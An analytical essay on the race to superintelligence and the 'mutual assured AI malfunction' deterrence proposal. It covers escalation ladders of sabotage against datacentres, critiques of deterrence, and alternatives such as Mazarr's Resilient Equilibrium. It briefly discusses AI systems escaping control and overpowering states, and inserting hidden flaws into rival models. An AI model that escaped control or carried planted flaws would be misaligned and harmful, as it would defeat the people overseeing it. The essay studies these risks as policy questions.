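Defenders can reply to these critics that AI development would not be cautious without the project either. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If American companies will race anyway, a government project could improve their security and stop them from racing each other. It could also give up some of its lead to work on safety, which no company could do alone without falling behind the others.

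This is a good argument for more government control but a weaker one for a race. The government could require better security and coordinate pauses without announcing that it meant to reach AGI before China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner does not properly consider a pause, and that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic about avoiding nuclear war.

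Aschenbrenner responds to the danger of a coup by arguing that superintelligence would be safer under elected leaders, courts and the military chain of command than under a company's chief executive. He points out that the US armed forces could already seize power, and that longstanding laws and norms prevent it. But those safeguards depend partly on officers who can refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots would free a foreign dictator from that check, and they could do the same for an American president. Senate confirmation of the project's leaders would not help much if those leaders no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

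Supporters could also give up the claim that superintelligence would be decisive. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and a system that escaped control would be less likely to overpower a state. But losing the race would no longer threaten the country's survival, so there would be less reason to take large risks to win it. Katzke and Futerman add that the United States can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that both parties backed this broader aim at a congressional hearing in June.

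### What the American government has done

The closest official counterpart to the proposal so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He told the Department of Energy, which runs laboratories that grew out of the original project, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. Trump also asked the department to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

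Like the Commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission relies on partnerships with private companies. But its stated aim is to speed up science, and the order does not set AGI as a goal or merge the companies trying to build it. A rival would have much less reason to attack a platform for fusion research than a project seeking dominance. However, the same supercomputers could serve either purpose, and a foreign government might not believe that they would be used only for science.

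The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that Washington would come to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. But a task force can coordinate agencies without building anything, and private companies still own the strongest American models. Aschenbrenner expected the full project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

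### Is China running the same race?

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with targets for the size of the industry. That is an ambitious industrial policy, but it is not a plan to build superintelligence before anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI.

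More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a different kind of competition. It concluded in a joint report in November that China was deliberately spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. It also found that the state supported this strategy with policy and capital, and that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. A government trying to monopolise superintelligence would be unlikely to give away its best models, although it could release some and keep better ones secret.

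An American project that locked down its models would make such extraction harder but would also give China a stronger reason to start its own project.

A secret programme might not show up in public evidence. American intelligence did not foresee the first Soviet atomic test, and Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time. But governments can also overestimate a rival. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Kuiken's assumption would justify a race whatever the evidence about China, and a Chinese official could justify racing the United States by assuming the same about it.

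## Mutual assured AI malfunction: how deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

Instead of racing, two governments that assume the worst about each other could each make sure they are able to stop the other from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed this in March 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it can succeed, and they hope this threat will discourage states from trying. They call such sabotage a "maiming attack", whether it is a covert computer intrusion or a missile strike on a datacentre.

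### Why rivals would intervene

The scheme rests on a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which could undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it, which could undermine everyone's. Both outcomes endanger the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

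This means that governments do not have to settle how hard superintelligence would be to control. Suppose a rival counts domination by the builder as a loss of 800 and a loss of control as a loss of 1,000 (these figures are invented). The rival's expected loss is 820 if the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, and 980 if it is 90 per cent. The rival would want to intervene whether it was optimistic or pessimistic about AI safety.

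The expected loss depends far more on how likely the project is to produce superintelligence. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss falls to between 41 and 49, which might justify a cyberattack but hardly a war.

The danger from a state that keeps control of its superintelligence depends on distrust. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published with the original paper, makes the same point to American readers by reversing the roles. If Beijing were about to reach superintelligence first, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, so Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to make similar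 threats against them. Putin has little chance of winning the race, so Russia would give up less than China by stopping it.

Sabotage could also give a threatened state an alternative to war. In the earlier example of a shift in power, B attacked because it expected 530 from war in the first year and at most 170 from peace. Suppose B could instead cancel A's coming advantage by sabotage, losing 10 in the process, and A did not retaliate. The two sides would stay equally strong, an even division worth 550 to each would hold, and B would end up with 540. If A foresaw this, it would have no reason to start the project, and both sides could have the full 550. But 540 is only 10 more than B expects from war. If B needed three such attacks, it would be left with 520 and would rather fight, so sabotage can replace war only if the saboteur loses little and the effects last.

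### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from least to most violent. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building. Spies try not to be noticed, but a government that assumes they are there will also assume it cannot finish a dangerous project in secret.

The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that it runs late or produces disappointing results. This is a poor way to send a message, because the victim may blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the victim does not have to know who was responsible, since a government that expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to invest in the project.

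An overt cyberattack on a datacentre or its power supply is much harder to misread. The attacker shows that it can reach the project and is willing to be seen doing so, but the damage may still be repairable. By physically attacking a datacentre, a state would show that it considers the project worth risking a war over. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some leaders might consider this if everything else failed, but that it would probably be unnecessary. On the top rung, states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes part of whatever military confrontation already exists between them.

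In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes a longer escalation ladder that includes assassinations of researchers and ends in nuclear detonations. He thinks states become much less likely to act as the escalation required increases.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate one rung at a time, with each step showing growing alarm and a willingness to go further, so that the other side can slow down or negotiate before anyone fires a missile. They consider an intelligence recursion the activity most worth deterring. A state that ignored the early steps and moved its project into a bunker would reveal something about its intentions, and they think its rivals could then justifiably consider stronger measures.

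### Why the authors call this the default

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states will find themselves in MAIM even if nobody adopts it as a policy, though they do not mean that governments already behave this way. In a March 2025 podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. He expects it to take hold when more leaders believe that superintelligence could arrive soon.

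Deterrence by sabotage depends on AI projects being easy to find and hard to protect. The largest training runs need datacentres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are difficult to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

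In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private datacentres. The strikes confirm that datacentres are hard to defend. They are much weaker evidence about whether a state at peace would attack an AI project on a nuclear power's own soil, because Iran was already at war and chose commercial sites in neighbouring countries.

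In July 2026 the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Ruining a training run would require more access than that, but an intelligence agency has far more resources than a startup.

A government could try to escape this vulnerability by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary datacentre and that it could cost several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the chips and replacing them with better ones would also be harder. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack the site while it was half built. If an ordinary datacentre takes a year, the underground one would take two to four years more, which is longer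 than any lead the United States now has over China.

These facts could change. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi points out that developers have so far made little effort to hide or shield their work, and could spread it over smaller sites with some loss of efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore do not rely on the default lasting by itself.

### Keeping rivals vulnerable

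If states are going to threaten each other's AI projects anyway, Hendrycks and colleagues want the threats to be as predictable as possible. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a country that lost power at a datacentre would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a general war.

They would also build the most important datacentres far from cities. This follows "city avoidance", the Cold War idea that the superpowers should aim their missiles at each other's military bases and spare the population. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a saboteur could stop a datacentre without bombing anything, by disabling the power plant next to it. If the same plant supplied a city, the attack would harm people who had nothing to do with AI and put their government under pressure to retaliate.

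The most unusual recommendation is that states should not make their AI projects too secure. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strictly limit their missile defences so that neither would feel safe from retaliation. Similarly, a state whose AI project was safe from sabotage could bid for dominance without fear of interruption.

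Hardening would also rule out the milder forms of sabotage. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, a worried rival would have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, possibly before a new bunker was finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this situation dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner's plan for an American project, with its secure site and vetted staff, would lead directly to it.

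States would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The same kinds of chips can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a threat against every datacentre would threaten the whole economy. Hendrycks suggests that an AI that could find nuclear submarines or mobile launchers would be a reason for sabotage, while one that was expert in virology would mostly be a reason for the great powers to cooperate, since they all want to keep it away from terrorists.

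Inspections would help a government show that its datacentres had not crossed that line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could assist the inspectors, who might then see fewer secrets while checking for forbidden work. Hendrycks compares this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War adversaries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

Both precedents worked for years, but the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. States could abandon MAIM too, and one that secretly hardened its datacentres during a standoff could gain much more than one that refused a surveillance flight.

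### Chips, terrorists and competition

Deterrence is the first of the strategy's three parts. The second is nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors" whom threats might not deter. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium and require developers to protect their models from theft. The third is competitiveness, which includes making AI chips outside Taiwan and using AI in the armed forces. States could still compete over robots, drones and economic growth while holding back from superintelligence.

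Some parts of the strategy conflict with each other. A company has to protect its models from criminals while leaving China's intelligence services some access to its network, and few security engineers would know how to do that. A more robust chip supply would protect the United States if China invaded Taiwan, but it would also remove one way for a rival to slow an American project.

### Prevention before the fact

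The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack, as a nuclear power does, a state threatens to stop its rival from becoming able to attack. By the usual definitions this is prevention, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

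Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation for an action, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action unlikely to succeed. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, while MAIM relies mainly on denial. Suppose an AI project costs 100, success would be worth 1,000 and the chance of success is 50 per cent. The project's expected value to the state is then 400. If sabotage would stop nine out of ten projects that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 5 per cent and the expected value to −50. The state would do better not to start the project, even if it feared no punishment.

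A single successful saboteur is enough to stop a project. If three rivals each had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5 per cent. Having more rivals also makes a false alarm more likely when the project is harmless, because the state has to satisfy the most suspicious of them.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which is safe only if each side's weapons can survive an attack. Under MAIM, the means of sabotage must survive but the AI projects must stay vulnerable, so a government has to protect its hackers' access to the rival's datacentres while leaving its own datacentres exposed.

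Timing is probably MAIM's greatest disadvantage. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait for proof that it has been attacked and still respond. A saboteur has to decide whether a project is dangerous from incomplete evidence, because the rival could have superintelligence by the time there is proof. This brings back Schelling's problem of the radar operator and the seagull, except that a mistaken cyberattack would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch.

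MAIM does not have to work perfectly to be useful, however. A single failure of nuclear deterrence may end in catastrophe, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state raced despite the threats of sabotage, the sabotage would still slow it down, and the cost of protecting itself would leave it less to spend on research. They also argue that MAIM would not need to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. It would need to hold for only "some years", until states could build something more reliable.

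### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, but not forever. In their conclusion, they hope that states that avoid the most dangerous moves will grow rich from ordinary AI, and that détente will follow. The great powers could then carry out a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, accepting very little risk and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits.

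Hendrycks and Khoja also explain how rivals might come to agree to a voluntary halt. A government is unlikely to accept one unless it can detect cheating and respond to it. States that can already watch and disable each other's projects would have both abilities in a crude form. Inspectors could gradually replace spies, and an agreed response to violations could replace sabotage by whichever state was most alarmed.

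The threat of sabotage helps with the commitment problem in the meantime, because neither side has to trust the other's promise to hold back. The problem returns at the end, when a joint project would have to be arranged so that no member could seize the system once it worked. By then, the rivals could not rely on sabotage to stop one another. The plan includes little detail on this last step, which resembles what Oppenheimer's group attempted in 1946 with its proposal to spread atomic plants among countries.

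### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM combines a forecast with a recommendation, and people can accept one without the other. The forecast is that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence. The recommendation is that they should preserve this condition and make it more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that they are describing maiming attacks, not advocating them. But the op-ed in Time goes beyond description by urging the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to make the threat explicit.

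Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three steps and gives his own probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

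Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one person's judgement, and raising each by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39 per cent. Even so, someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can still conclude that the forecast as a whole will probably fail, which is a problem for proponents who call this condition the default.

The recommendation depends on values as well as probabilities. In Delaney's account, a successful standoff under MAIM gives researchers more time to make AI safe, and the United States and China then share the future. Without MAIM, the United States races ahead with a lower chance of making AI safe, but gets the future to itself if it succeeds. Suppose the extra time raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, and that a safe future is worth 100 whether or not it is shared. Ignoring the risk of war, the standoff is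 then worth 80 and the race 50. If nuclear war is worth nothing, the standoff is the better choice as long as its chance of leading to one is below 37.5 per cent. For an American who values a shared future at only 70, that limit drops to about 11 per cent.

The two claims also support each other less than they might seem to. If sabotage will happen regardless of what anyone recommends, even people who dislike MAIM have reason to want remote datacentres and clear warnings. Otherwise, the recommendation amounts to persuading governments to prepare attacks they would not have considered on their own.

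In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's report on AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* urges policymakers to run a simulated crisis to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project, and calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI. Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. This closely follows the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. But CNAS also concludes that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. A government that agreed would have less reason to sabotage a rival's project.

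## Would the threat of sabotage deter? Objections, replies and alternatives

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that a state might want to sabotage a rival's AI project, but they doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter the rival. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out what a deterrent threat needs. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to explain the line beforehand and notice when the rival crosses it. That state also needs the means and the will to respond. Finally, the rival must stand to lose more from the response than it would gain by crossing the line, and its leaders must take those losses and gains into account.

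Abecassis thought MAIM was weakest on red lines, but critics have criticized nearly all of these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

A government must recognise a dangerous project early enough to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and datacentres is not enough, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers and using far less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the result surprised them.

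A government could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and Washington taking this for a rush to superintelligence. Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a state watches 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous. Its spies recognise a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so a government that acted on every alarm would attack harmless projects about twice as often as dangerous ones.

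Arnold has other worries about spying. China would have to watch at least a dozen American developers, and either side could spread false information to make its own work look less advanced. The agents who monitor a project could also steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes escalation more likely, but say that this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They expect MAIM to help, because states could use the threat of sabotage to press each other for inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but cannot credibly threaten to respond to violations it cannot see without them. He may overstate the problem, since spies already learn a good deal. Even incomplete intelligence could make a threat credible enough to obtain inspections, which could then provide more information.

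For now, though, Arnold has the stronger argument. In November 2026, outside researchers had OpenAI's own measurements and still disagreed about whether its faster progress was the start of a recursion or a recovery from earlier delays. A foreign intelligence service would often have less information. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems, because R1 narrowed the American lead but did not overtake the American models, and a rival has little reason to sabotage a follower that stays behind.

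Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Schelling's model suggests that this fear is partly misplaced. A surprise attack is tempting if it leaves the victim unable to hit back, but destroying a rival's datacentre leaves its hackers and missiles intact and gives it a reason to use them. The exception would be a rival that depended on AI in that datacentre for its hacking, and such dependence is becoming more plausible.

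### Red lines and small steps

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. The red line is impossible to miss. Governments can see an attack coming and know who launched it. They can be confident that their own weapons will survive and reach their targets, and they are unlikely to lose control of those weapons. Both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find each feature missing or doubtful in MAIM.

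They worry particularly about "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. If the United States improves its models slightly every month, China may never find the right moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a red line, an intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not require precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. Delaney adds that NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably intrude more often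 if it knew that nobody would shoot.

But a vague line works best when actors lose little by staying well away from it. Russia loses very little by keeping its aircraft out of allied airspace, whereas a company that stopped well short of a recursion would give up AI that could speed up its research and earn a great deal of money.

The recursion line is also easier to evade than it looks. If only fully autonomous research counts, a project in which people still did a tenth of the work would not cross the line, even though it could run at up to ten times its former pace. Abecassis adds that developers cannot give a model new abilities one at a time. A model that writes software better will usually be better at AI research too, and its developers cannot reliably predict by how much.

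Wildeford and Delaney are right that the line is unclear. Governments could instead draw it at a certain speed of progress, whoever does the work. That line would be harder to evade by small steps, but the speed would also be harder to measure from abroad.

### Could a recursion outrun the response?

Abecassis thinks that rivals would have to react by the start of a recursion at the latest, and that the process might be over before they had identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. The evidence so far supports them. Davidson estimates that AI has made research at Anthropic about twice as fast, which is a large change but would not leave other governments only days to respond.

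A few months might still be too short for MAIM to work as its supporters intend. Suppose a recursion takes nine months. A rival's spies need three months to be confident that it has begun, and the government needs another month to decide what to do. It then takes three steps up the escalation ladder, waiting six weeks after each to see whether the other side backs down. The whole process takes more than eight months. A government that saw the deadline approaching would be tempted to skip the milder steps, which are meant to prevent a war.

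The leading state has a reason to hurry too. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Factories and datacentres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a rival would have more warning. But everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence. They therefore concede much of Abecassis's point, although they would keep the recursion line for as long as it was workable.

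### Why stop if the only penalty is being stopped?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a maiming attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the state has already spent. In the earlier example, a project cost 100, success was worth 1,000, and sabotage cut the chance of success to 5 per cent, so starting the project had an expected value of −50. But a state that has already spent the 100 can expect 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from carrying on and nothing from stopping, so it would carry on unless finishing cost more than another 50. The threat is therefore most likely to deter states that have not yet invested much, unlike the United States and China.

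Sabotage may also be less effective than the example assumes. Abecassis points out that if sabotage corrupts a training run, developers can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. He took part in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. He saw the sabotage slow both sides but never stop either, and he notes that the sample is small. If sabotage cut the chance of success only from 50 to 30 per cent, the project would be worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200 even to a state that had not started.

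A state could make the penalty heavier by threatening things other than the AI project, but this would move from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still slow and expose a state that raced despite the threat, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods might lead it to choose safer ones. These are real benefits, but neither amounts to deterring a race. A delay helps safety only if researchers use the time well, and a government under attack might tell them to use it to catch up.

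The RAND researchers have the stronger case on deterrence itself, with one qualification from Abecassis. Risk-averse leaders may refuse to fund an enormous project that will probably fail, even if its expected value is positive.

### Would a state dare to attack?

States can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

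Suppose China's leaders count American dominance as a loss of 800 and nuclear war as a loss of 2,000, and think an American project has a 50 per cent chance of producing dominance. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 400. If a missile strike were certain to end the project, China would do better to attack as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 20 per cent. If the strike only halved the project's chance of success, that limit would fall to about 11 per cent. A state that doubts its sabotage will work therefore has less reason to take the risk, and its threats are less credible.

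Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, even though a saboteur can succeed without being identified. This is a good answer for covert cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other without starting wars, but it does not help much with missile strikes, which nobody could carry out anonymously.

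Their example of the American generals also counts against them. They use it to show that a vague threat has protected the American power grid from a devastating cyberattack. If so, the same threat may protect the power stations that supply datacentres, and Hendrycks has suggested those stations as targets for sabotage.

Some forms of interference carry less risk. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or just claim to have done so, which could leave the United States unable to trust its own AI in a war. A defender of MAIM commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack too, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft destroys nothing, so it is much less likely to start a war, but it would speed up the follower instead of slowing the leader.

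The critics are probably right that threats to bomb datacentres on a nuclear power's territory would lack credibility in peacetime. That also weakens milder threats such as hacking, which is meant to warn of something worse. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Would leaders believe the danger?

A government that does not expect superintelligence to shift the balance of power will not risk a war to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a datacentre as outrageous. To reverse that judgement, leaders would have to be very confident in a forecast about a technology nobody has seen. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

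Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuading, because it is already their job to spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. They add that norms can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

States will probably prepare for sabotage, but political leaders would have to decide whether to carry it out. In early 2026, Mazarr found that most reports described Chinese officials as seeing a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concluded in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

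American rhetoric might help change Chinese leaders' minds. Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials also may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

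Hendrycks and Khoja may therefore prove right about what leaders will come to believe, but the current evidence favours Wildeford and Delaney.

### Are these problems of MAIM or of the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja's most general reply is that many objections to MAIM are really objections to building superintelligence. They argue that spies would misread their rivals and breakthroughs would surprise governments with or without MAIM. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

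Rendall and colleagues give some support to this, for reasons that do not depend on a doctrine of sabotage. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side in a confrontation may believe that it is stronger. One side may also not know that the other has already broken into its systems. Even if AI could never make a first strike safe, governments could be quick to attack in a crisis because they fear that it might.

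The reply is much less convincing if states would not otherwise attack each other's projects. Halving the danger of each confrontation reduces the total risk of war only if the chance of a confrontation less than doubles. Suppose that without MAIM there is a 25 per cent chance that states attack each other's projects, and that each confrontation has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war, so the total risk is 5 per cent. Clear warnings and remote datacentres under MAIM might cut the danger of each confrontation to 10 per cent. But if MAIM also led governments to prepare for sabotage, and this raised the chance of a confrontation to 60 per cent, the total risk would rise to 6 per cent.

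Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect MAIM to make confrontations more frequent and more dangerous. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other's work almost to paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fewer confrontations, because states that foresee sabotage will not make bids for dominance. Who is right depends on whether the threat would deter, so this reply cannot settle the objections about deterrence. It does answer critics who compare MAIM with a calm world in which nobody fears superintelligence.

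### Should governments publicise the threat?

A threat cannot deter a government that has not heard of it. That is why the op-ed in Time called for an explicit American threat, and Delaney similarly advises supporters of MAIM to make China more aware of the dangers of racing to superintelligence.

Threatening war over superintelligence may encourage a rival to pursue it, because the threat signals that the technology is worth fighting for. If Mazarr and Rendall's group are right about China, a public American threat could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage and lead China to start a programme it did not have before.

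To prove that it can carry out a threatened cyberattack, a state has to reveal something about how it got into its rival's datacentre, and the rival can then lock it out. Public threats are also hard to give in to. Wildeford and Delaney note that if an American president negotiated after a Chinese threat, opponents might call it giving in to blackmail. Xi would face the same difficulty after an American threat.

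Whether threats of sabotage reduce or increase the danger of an attack depends on what each side already believes. If both governments were secretly preparing sabotage, telling each other what would provoke an attack would probably reduce the danger. If neither expects a sudden loss of power, a public threat from one side seems more likely to increase it. Officials could explain their red lines in private and promise to leave the other side's projects alone if it did not cross them. Abecassis also wants researchers to study how states could combine threats with assurances and offers to share the benefits of AI.

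### Mutual restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a promise not to carry it out. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like attempts at domination.
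- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, and would build systems to detect misuse, loss of control and the sources of attacks.
- **Investment.** It would keep up in AI research and in the practical use of AI, so that it never became desperate enough to attack.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, protect essential services and prepare to keep working when some of them failed.

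Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. It could reduce the incentive to attack because a rival would gain less from sabotaging an AI industry that could absorb the damage, and because a state that could survive its rival's AI would have less to fear from falling behind.

In the earlier example of a shift in power, B would have had no need to attack if stronger defences had kept its chance of winning a later war above 41 per cent. Resilience would have to prevent most of the shift, though not all of it.

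This could work if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects. He argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, arrive at different times in different fields, and take years to produce new weapons and goods. No country would then suddenly gain total dominance. The main dangers would be a growing number of separate incidents, such as terrorist attacks and AI systems causing harm on their own, which a country cannot prevent by bombing a rival's datacentres.

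The promises are the weakest part, because a state that expected a decisive disadvantage would have the same reason to break a promise not to attack as B had to start a war. Mazarr accepts that promises alone cannot overcome the distrust between the United States and China. They could still help when states are less afraid. If both governments had renounced sabotage, an unexplained power failure at a datacentre would be less likely to look like an attack.

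The parts are also in some tension, because the United States would try to find out everything about China's AI while concealing much of its own. If China did the same, both would know less, and each would have more reason to assume the worst.

### Can the leader promise not to dominate?

Patell and Guest study a different promise, in which the United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering how a state might earn that trust.

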